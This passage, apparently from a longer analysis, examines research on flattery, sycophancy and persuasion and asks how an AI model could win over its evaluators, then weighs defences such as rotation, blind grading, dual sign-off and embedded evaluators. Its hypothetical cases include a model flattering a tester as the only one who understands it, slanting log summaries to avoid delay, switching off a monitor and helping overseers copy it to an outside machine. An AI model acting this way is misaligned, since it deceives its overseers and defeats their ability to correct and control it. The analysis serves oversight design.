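Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave each of them sincere praise, praise they knew had nothing to do with their work, or neutral comments. Compared with the neutral group, people who got the empty praise felt better, thought they had performed better and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded much like the people who got sincere praise.

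With about 14 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that empty praise works as well as sincere praise. The participants also knew only that the praise was meaningless. They had no reason to suspect, as an overseer might, that it was meant to get something from them.

Later experiments also measured whether people believed a computer that flattered them, and flattery was less effective at winning belief. *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (Hazel, 2008) describes an experiment in which the communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee had people play a trivia game with a computer they knew might be wrong. Praise improved players' impressions of the computer, but only among women and only when a cartoon character on the screen delivered it. The praise also made players more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less likely to follow its suggestions.

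*What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (Lee, 2010) again found that people liked a flattering computer more but were more likely to dismiss its answers. This extra suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time. People seem to have treated the praise as a warning sign only when they had attention to spare. An evaluator with a report due and several conversations open is probably closer to the people doing two tasks.

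Experience with computers may not protect people from flattery. Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which flattery worked on experienced users but not on inexperienced ones. The experienced users tended to believe the flattering computer and judged its performance more favourably. Most people in an informal survey had expected the opposite. The experiment's result conflicts with Lee's finding that flattery makes people more doubtful, perhaps because Lee's trivia players already knew that the computer could be wrong.

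People may no longer react to computers in this way. In 1994, Nass and colleagues found that people were more polite about a computer when they evaluated it on the same machine (an average rating of 5.6) than on an identical one next door (4.5). Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people instead of 20, and the average rating was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new.

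That study failed to replicate the politeness experiment, not the flattery one. The desktop computer also did not call itself "I" or show emotion, whereas a current model converses fluently and can praise something specific you just did. Still, if the reaction does wear off with familiarity, overseers should lose it sooner than most people.

### What remains after people discount a flatterer

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested flattery with an obvious motive. According to a summary from their university in Hong Kong (HKUST, 2010), people read a department store's leaflet that complimented their fashion sense, then evaluated the leaflet and the store. Some had five seconds for each answer, while others could take as long as they liked. The hurried group gave much more favourable answers and rated the store as more sincere. Chan and Sengupta conclude that people automatically like the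 flatterer, then correct for this when they have time to think.

The correction doesn't replace the liking, though. In another experiment, people chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store that hadn't flattered them. The flatterer's coupon was chosen by 54% of those who decided immediately and 80% of those who came back to decide three days later. By then, the thought that the store was only trying to sell them something apparently came to mind less easily, while the pleasant impression remained.

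The samples were probably small. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* mentions 55 students in one of the studies. If the coupon experiment was the same size and split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the 26-point difference would run from about 2 to 50 points. The delay probably had an effect, but we can't say how large it was.

In a third experiment, people read about the store's drawbacks, such as high prices and a limited range. Their considered opinion of the store fell, but their automatic one did not. Likewise, an evaluator might lower their stated opinion of a model after reading a damaging test result, but keep a warm feeling about it that affects how they judge the next ambiguous case. The automatic liking was weaker in people who had written about one of their own good qualities before they saw the leaflet. This suggests flattery works partly by meeting a need to feel good about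 yourself, and has less effect when something else has already met that need.

These experiments come closest to testing whether flattery works on people who know its purpose, and it seems to work partly. But the shoppers gave up nothing by choosing a coupon, and none of them had a duty to judge the store fairly.

### Flattered chief executives

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, studied people whose decisions had much larger consequences. They surveyed chief executives of large and mid-sized American companies (451 in the final sample) and more than 3,000 managers and directors who dealt with them. The managers and directors said how often they had slightly exaggerated their praise of the chief executive's insight, or had claimed to agree more than they did. On average, each had exaggerated their praise between three and four times in the past year.

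Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing how chief executives rated their own judgement with how their colleagues rated it. Chief executives who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident. When their companies were doing badly, the overconfident ones changed strategy less, and performance tended to stay low. Among struggling companies, chief executives who received one standard deviation more flattery than average were 64% more likely to later lose their jobs.

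Flattered chief executives had heard about as much bad news as the others, so their colleagues don't seem to have withheld it. The executives apparently gave it less weight. A flattered overseer could do the same with a worrying transcript, even if nobody hid it.

The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other (0.24² ≈ 0.06). Because this was a survey, something else could have caused both. Park and colleagues checked several alternatives, including narcissism and the chief executives' overconfidence the year before, and the results held.

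It is less clear how many of the chief executives knew they were being flattered. Their counts of the compliments closely matched the flatterers' own, so they remembered them well, but they may have thought they deserved them. Park and colleagues cite research showing that people readily spot flattery aimed at others but are much less cynical about flattery aimed at themselves. Some flattery is also hard to spot, such as flattery in the form of a request for advice. A model might please an evaluator more by asking how they would handle a difficult case than by calling them a genius.

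When Park et al. accounted for flattery from chief executives' colleagues, praise in the business press was no longer associated with strategy. They suggest that chief executives respect other executives' opinions more than journalists'. If so, evaluators who respect a model would be more affected by its praise.

Earlier studies by Westphal and Stern found that managers who flattered a chief executive were more likely to get that executive's recommendation for a seat on another company's board. A recommendation is quite similar to a lenient report, because it takes little effort to write and other people rely on it. But these chief executives damaged their own careers without betraying anyone, so the study provides little evidence on whether flattery can lead someone to knowingly break a duty.

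### Models that take the user's side

Much of what AI models do to please people is agreement rather than compliments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | How often people endorsed the user | How often models did |
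|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deception and forgery | No figure | 47% |

The headline result, that models endorse users "49% more often than humans", must be a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. According to Stanford (2026), it combines the advice requests and the forum posts, and people endorsed none of the forum posts. The 87% in the table is also a difference in percentage points. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so current models may endorse users more or less often.

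Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. After eight rounds, those whose model had taken their side felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the model's answers higher, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some people called a model "objective" or "honest" when it had only echoed their views.

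A friendly tone made no significant difference to people's judgements of themselves. An overseer who watches for gushing compliments could therefore miss a neutrally worded answer that has the same effect.

In another of the experiments, some participants thought the advice came from a person and others thought it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted the adviser less and rated the advice as worse, but it changed their view of their own behaviour just as much. This helps to separate the two kinds of status influence, because lowering the adviser's standing did little to reduce the effect of being told that you are right. But participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected, so the adviser's standing still mattered to some extent.

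Nobody told the participants that the AI tended to take people's side, so the experiment tested general distrust of AI rather than knowledge of its flattery. It also had no neutral condition. The other model disapproved of what people had done, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves.

A model that takes everyone's side would tell a harsh evaluator that they were right to be harsh, so it doesn't necessarily make overseers lenient. Evaluators would become surer of what they already thought, which helps the AI only when they were leaning its way. Extra trust favors the AI more consistently, because harsh and lenient evaluators alike might think the model more reliable than it is.

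### How training produces flattery without a plan

Developers commonly train models by showing people two replies to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then adjust the model to produce more of what people prefer. If people slightly prefer replies that agree with them, this process can give the model a strong tendency to agree.

Suppose that two replies are equally accurate but one agrees with the user, and people choose that one 55% of the time. Its odds of being preferred are 55 to 45, or about 1.22. In the standard mathematical description of this training, the model's odds of giving the agreeable reply end up multiplied by

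(55/45)^(1/β),

where β measures how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds go up by a factor of 1.22¹⁰, or about 7.4. A model that used to give the agreeable reply half the time now gives it 88% of the time. (The figures are illustrative, and real training doesn't reach this theoretical end point exactly.) At no stage does the model need a plan to win anyone over.

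An overseer who looks for an ulterior motive behind such a model's praise may correctly conclude that there is none. This could falsely reassure them, because the praise is no better evidence of their ability than a schemer's praise would be.

Researchers have found some evidence for this account. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues traced models' habit of giving in to users to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. But the cause is not settled. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy across the stages of training and, as its title suggests, looks for causes other than people's preferences. Models might also learn some of the habit from their initial training text, in which people often agree with each other.

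Greater capability doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early work by Perez and colleagues, which found that larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred.

The sycophancy tests that researchers use in 2026 measure different things. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another how often it mirrors the user's opinions, and a third, the only one close to flattery, how often it goes too far to protect the user's self-image. The rates also depend on the wording. In an older experiment by Laban and colleagues, asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models, but *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that results can shift substantially when users phrase something as a question instead of an assertion. The automated judges that score these tests often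 haven't been compared with what people would call sycophantic. A developer might therefore report a low score for a model that still flatters its evaluators.

### How much praise could buy

Participants in these experiments chose coupons, rated computers and felt less inclined to apologise, but none gave up anything close to a career. In the spy cases, recognition was rarely the main motive, though it sometimes added to others. Praise alone therefore seems very unlikely to persuade an overseer to copy a model to an outside machine.

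Flattery can win goodwill and small favours much more easily than it can persuade an overseer to knowingly break a rule, and it may reduce checking more easily still. Overseers weigh up whether to break a rule only when they realise they would be breaking one. A tester who has become overconfident may stop testing early without seeing that as a breach.

Suppose a model has an independent 5% chance of misbehaving in each test. A careful tester who runs 60 tests has about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of missing the problem. If months of praise for their instincts lead the tester to stop after 30, that chance rises to about 21%. The tester hasn't traded anything for the praise and would honestly deny having done the AI a favour. Knowing that the model flatters people would help only if the tester also realised that their confidence came from the flattery.

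The evidence for this last route is indirect, because it comes from chief executives and from people discussing their private quarrels. We don't know how much praising an evaluator changes the number of tests they run.

### "Only you understand this"

Some compliments also make a claim about other people. Suppose a log shows a model ignoring an instruction, and the model tells its tester that only the tester understands what really happened. This implies that colleagues would misread the log. If so, an ordinary report could lead the developer to retrain or withdraw a harmless model, and the tester may be the only person who can prevent it.

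A tester who accepts all of this softens the report out of conviction that this prevents an injustice, and no longer for praise.

The change also limits the effect of distrust. A tester may decide that the model says such things to everyone and still believe that their colleagues are too quick to see sabotage. Like other grievances against an employer, that belief can persist however much the tester doubts the model.

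One way to tell the two motives apart is to imagine an equally capable colleague offering to take over the case. Someone who only wants the model to get a fair hearing should be relieved that another person understands it. Someone who enjoys being its special interpreter would probably feel a little disappointed, and might find reasons why the colleague wasn't suitable. Many people would feel some of both, as Ana Montes may have when her Cuban handlers gave her a cause and also treated her as someone whose judgement they trusted.

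## What protects an overseer when there is no promise to distrust?

An overseer can decide not to believe an AI's promises, but it is much harder to decide not to like a model or to forget a good argument. Protection against conviction, attachment and flattery therefore depends largely on how an organisation arranges the overseer's work.

Kelman's model suggests a different defence for overseers against each inducement, because each kind of influence ends under different conditions. People who accept influence for a reward stop when they no longer expect the reward. People who accept it to maintain a relationship stop when the relationship no longer gives them what they wanted from it. People who have absorbed an idea into their own values give it up only when they decide that something else would serve those values better.

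| What won the overseer over | What should weaken it | What it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| A promised reward | Doubt that the AI will pay | A transfer, if the overseer still expects payment |
| Attachment | Time away from the model | Certainty that the AI will never pay |
| Praise or a special role | Reports the model can't see, and cases shared with colleagues | Knowing that the model flatters everyone |
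| Conviction | Evidence that favouring the AI would harm what the overseer cares about | A transfer to another project |

Time can weaken a conviction too. The opinions people formed in one conversation with an AI had mostly faded five to ten months later. But Ana Montes kept spying for Cuba after the policy that first outraged her had ended, so a developer can't count on convictions fading.

### Rotating the overseers

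Organisations often rotate overseers to stop them from getting too close to the people they oversee. In 1998 the German government issued a directive to rotate staff in sensitive posts. The economist Klaus Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn and described the experiment in *Staff Rotation* (1999), which appeared in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

In each of 30 rounds, one participant played a firm and another played a public official. The firm could offer a bribe of up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and the official received three times whatever they accepted. The official then made an honest decision, which paid each player 36, or a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. A corrupt decision also cost each of the 16 other participants 3 talers, so the pair together gained 14 and the others lost 48. Each accepted bribe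 carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

Abbink compared pairs who stayed together for all 30 rounds with players who got a new, randomly chosen partner each round. With rotation, the average bribe fell from 2.93 to 1.65 talers, and officials made the corrupt decision in 14.3% of rounds instead of 43.3%. The samples were small (18 fixed pairs and nine rotating groups of six), but both differences were statistically significant.

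However, Abbink's rotation broke up repeated exchange, so a firm could no longer reward a helpful official next time. In fixed pairs, firms offered 3.43 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one, and with rotation the difference was 1.20. The players had little chance to become fond of each other, because they sat in curtained cubicles and never learned who their partners were. An overseer who expects no payment from an AI already lacks the motive of a future reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rotation disrupts side deals, but weak evidence that it would help with an evaluator who likes a model, and almost no evidence about one who agrees with the model.

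Some officials also returned favours when they had nothing more to gain. With rotation, firms offered a bribe in about a third of rounds, and up to two in five of those offers led to a corrupt decision. By then the official already had the money and would have earned 6 talers more by being honest. An AI that does an evaluator's tedious work before the report is due might benefit from the same tendency to return favours.

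Later experiments mostly support Abbink's findings. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to return the favour to a stranger and more likely to keep the bribe and do nothing for it. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes, but it led officials to accept fewer bribes.

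Real overseers also lose knowledge when they move. The accounting researchers Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent reporting by American companies was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a client, and found no sign that it became more likely after many years. New auditors may miss things that auditors who know the company would catch, although companies in trouble may also change auditors more often. When the US Congress considered making companies switch audit firms, its Government Accountability Office reported in 2003 that nearly all the largest audit firms expected the first year's audit to cost over 20% more than later ones. Those firms had an interest in opposing the rule, but a new auditor does have more to learn about the company.

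Rotating AI evaluators may also fail to end their contact with the model. A bank examiner who moves to another bank stops seeing the first bank's staff, but an evaluator who moves to another team may still use the same model every day to write code.

Unlike a bank regulator, a developer can also rotate the AI. If each test uses a fresh copy with no memory of earlier sessions, the model can't refer to them or build on them. The evaluator still remembers those sessions, so they keep their expertise but may also keep some attachment. A developer could also reduce the model's warmth, as Kirk and colleagues did in their trials. The evaluator would then be testing a slightly different model from the one the public gets, which could hide the behaviour the test is meant to find.

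### Dividing the work

James Smith was Katrina Leung's FBI handler and also judged whether she was loyal. A developer can give those two jobs to different people. One evaluator could talk to the model, another could grade the transcripts without knowing which model produced them, and someone else could decide whether to release the model. The grader would have no relationship with the model to protect, and the model would have little chance to make the grader feel special.

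Handing the transcript to a separate grader protects much better against the influence of a friendship than against that of an argument. If the model gave the first evaluator a persuasive reason for ignoring an instruction, the grader will read the same reason in the transcript. A developer could instead give graders a list of what the model did, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran, without its explanations. The graders would then be harder to persuade, but they would also mistake more harmless bugs for sabotage.

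Adding reviewers has the same strength and the same weakness. Suppose three people review a dangerous model, each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, and release requires all three to agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three approve is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

If the errors instead come from a single argument that all three reviewers hear, and it convinces either all of them or none, the chance that all three approve is 10%, and the second and third reviewers add no protection.

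Real cases would fall in between, but closer to the bad end than one might hope. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model finds an argument that convinces everyone, and that otherwise each reviewer errs independently about 5.3% of the time, for an overall error rate of 10% per person. The chance that all three approve is still about 5%, or 50 times what it would be with fully independent errors. A developer would therefore gain more by keeping the model's case from one reviewer than by adding a fourth who hears it.

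Requiring agreement also leads to more false alarms. If each of three reviewers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless model, at least one will object about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

A second signature helps even more against large breaches, such as copying a model to an outside machine. In the earlier example, 50 overseers each had a 3.23% chance of giving way, and the chance that at least one did was about 81%. If the developer divides them into 25 fixed pairs and requires both members of a pair to approve, the chance that both members of at least one pair give way is about 3%. If any two overseers can approve together, the chance that at least two have given way is about 48%, though they would still have to find each other. Two people who had each secretly grown fond of a model might never do so, but people with a conviction often try to recruit others, and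 an AI that talked to all 50 could introduce them.

Fixed pairs have a drawback, because two people who always sign for each other are in the same position as Abbink's fixed partners. A developer could avoid this by having software randomly pick the second signer for each request.

Reviewers can also lose their independence by talking to one another. In *Biases in supervision* (2015), Remy Jansen and Margot Aelen, supervisors at the Dutch central bank, recommend that everyone state their own view before the group reaches a shared one. They also warn of "sunflower management", in which staff turn towards whatever they think their superiors want. If a manager is known to admire a model, three reviewers may all approve it even if none of them has heard its arguments.

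Overseers from different organisations are less likely to share a manager or a friendship. State and federal regulators take turns examining some American banks. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that the federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as the state examiners did. The state examiners may have been captured by the banks, or they may have cared more about the local economy, but nobody could have measured the difference if each bank had only had one regulator.

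### Training and written rules

Overseers could be taught to resist being won over, but Jansen and Aelen call it an illusion to think that individuals can counter their own biases, because people are better at spotting biases in others. They recommend that colleagues challenge one another. A supervisor might have to argue against a proposed decision, look at the case as an outsider would, or hold a pre-mortem, in which the group imagines that a decision has failed and works out why.

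A pre-mortem seems well suited to countering conviction. An evaluator who wants a model to cure diseases would have to imagine that the model was lying and describe the damage it went on to do. That damage is H in the earlier calculation, the harm a convinced overseer is most likely to leave out. A pre-mortem seems less suited to countering attachment, since people can describe a friend's faults in detail and still protect the friend.

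Jansen and Aelen also admit that there is little research on which of these methods work. Researchers disagree on whether diverse groups make better decisions, and too much diversity can make decisions worse. Experience of a problem alone doesn't remove the bias. Jansen and Aelen's recommendations draw on their own work as supervisors as well as published research, and concern humans overseeing human institutions.

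The evidence for warnings is better. A short paragraph about AI persuasion roughly halved the effect of that persuasion on political opinions, while just labelling a chatbot as an AI did almost nothing. But nobody seems to have tested whether a yearly training course affects an evaluator's reports months later. Strengthening evaluators' professional identity also looks promising based on the Dutch surveys, though they compared supervisors whose professional identity already differed and didn't test a way to change it.

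Written rules could help by leaving less to judgement. Jansen and Aelen cite research by Jeffrey Rachlinski in which American military judges relied less on intuition than many other judges, possibly because their legal code is so detailed. A developer could write down before a test that any attempt to switch off a monitor counts as a failure, whatever the reason. An evaluator who had grown fond of the AI would then have to break a clear rule to be lenient, instead of just describing the behaviour in kinder terms. Such rules work only for behaviour that somebody thought of in advance.

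A rule could also require evaluators to report personal appeals from a model, much as officials report gifts. A tester who heard that only they understood the model, or that the two of them could do great things together, would pass the remark to a colleague, who could decide whether it mattered. The tester wouldn't have to recognise it as a bribe first. Chesterfield and colleagues group the signs of cultural capture under closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks, which could help managers decide what else to look for. These indicators are a proposal for further research, though, so managers shouldn't use them to pass or fail evaluators.

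### A desk inside the company

Distance protects overseers from being won over, but it also limits what they can see. Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives evaluators more access but also brings them closer to the company. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It compares the six METR employees to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic concedes the comparison is imperfect.

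Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Reuters lists only customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. An evaluator with this much access can compare a model's summary of its logs with the logs themselves, which an outsider may never see. But people who share an office and exchange information this freely may start to feel like colleagues.

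Some of this closeness already existed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's disclosure lets readers take the ties into account but doesn't remove them.

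Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard is lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard can't address evaluators' fear of losing access next time if they write an unfavourable report. Future access is a reward they expect from the developer, which can provide it, so distrusting the AI's promises would not remove that fear.

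None of this shows that METR's evaluators have gone easy on Anthropic or Claude. It is also unclear if being close to Anthropic's staff would make them fonder of the model. Closeness to the staff and fondness for Claude could reinforce each other if the staff like Claude and speak warmly of it to the evaluators.

Bank examiners have much more power than AI evaluators, who can only investigate and report. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, says examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business or change its management, and in extreme cases can close it. She also concedes that they failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accused them afterwards of being too close to the banks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported these comments from a CNBC story in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). An AI evaluator who had been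 won over therefore could not release a model, but could fail to warn the people who decide whether to release it.

OpenAI's assessors have less access and are probably at less risk of becoming too close. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that evaluators discover their blind spots by talking to employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols.

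These limits make friendships with OpenAI's staff less likely, but they do little to prevent attachment to the model, which the assessors will be testing closely. They also give OpenAI some control over what the assessors learn. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes a term that lets Apollo publish what it hears from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

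Access usually seems worth some closeness to the company. Suppose, for illustration, that an outside evaluator has a 40% chance of finding a serious problem and always reports it, while an embedded one has an 80% chance. The embedded evaluator is still more useful as long as closeness leads them to leave out less than half of what they find. But people also trust a reassuring report more when it comes from an embedded evaluator, so it does more damage when it is wrong.

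The best arrangement might combine embedded evaluators who gather evidence with outsiders who judge it. This is currently difficult at Anthropic because even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, as Clubic reports. Confidentiality protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the colleagues best placed to notice a change in the six evaluators from checking their reasoning. A larger team could rotate some of its members. Large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

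Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for their work.

### Rules for the model

Developers can also try to stop the AI from exerting this influence in the first place. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to influence the people it answers to only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them from steering users towards the models' own agenda.

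Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 from the dangerous abilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It chose to handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

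Both frameworks treat persuasion mainly as a danger to the public. A model far too weak to cause severe harm across a society could still win over one tired evaluator. Developers would learn more about this risk to evaluators by measuring how much a model changes evaluators' judgements, which they could do by having other people grade the same transcripts.

A misaligned AI trying to win over its overseers would also have a reason to break these rules whenever it thought it could get away with it. Training could even teach it to manipulate people in ways its developers don't notice. The rules should work better against unplanned influence, such as the flattery models learn from people's preferences. They also make an evaluator's decision easier, because under a ban, a guilt trip from a model is a fault to report. But they don't cover the most effective method in the persuasion experiments.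 A model that gives an evaluator 37 relevant claims in 14 minutes may not be manipulating anyone, at least if the claims are true.

### The cost of not listening

The surest protection against an AI's arguments would be to ignore them all, but then an overseer couldn't learn from the correct ones. In the earlier quiz experiment, people's accuracy was 70.2% without help, 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. If r is the share of questions on which Claude is right, listening to it pays when

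82.4 × r + 55.1 × (1 − r) > 70.2,

which means when r is above about 55%. Someone who refused to listen to a model that was usually right would get more questions wrong.

Overseers should demand more than this, because releasing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a safe one. If being misled does ten times as much harm as being helped does good, r has to be above about 93%. But the model that slants only the one log summary in 500 that would delay its release is right 99.8% of the time, so it easily clears that threshold.

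An overseer could instead use the model's arguments to decide what to test next, but not to decide what the report says. If a model says it switched off a monitor because of a bug, the overseer looks for the bug. If they find it, they can clear the model without having to trust it. If they don't, the incident stays in the report, however convincing the explanation. This takes time, and some arguments can't be tested. If a model argues that it would behave well even if nobody could stop it, the overseer has to leave that claim out of the decision, even though it may be true.
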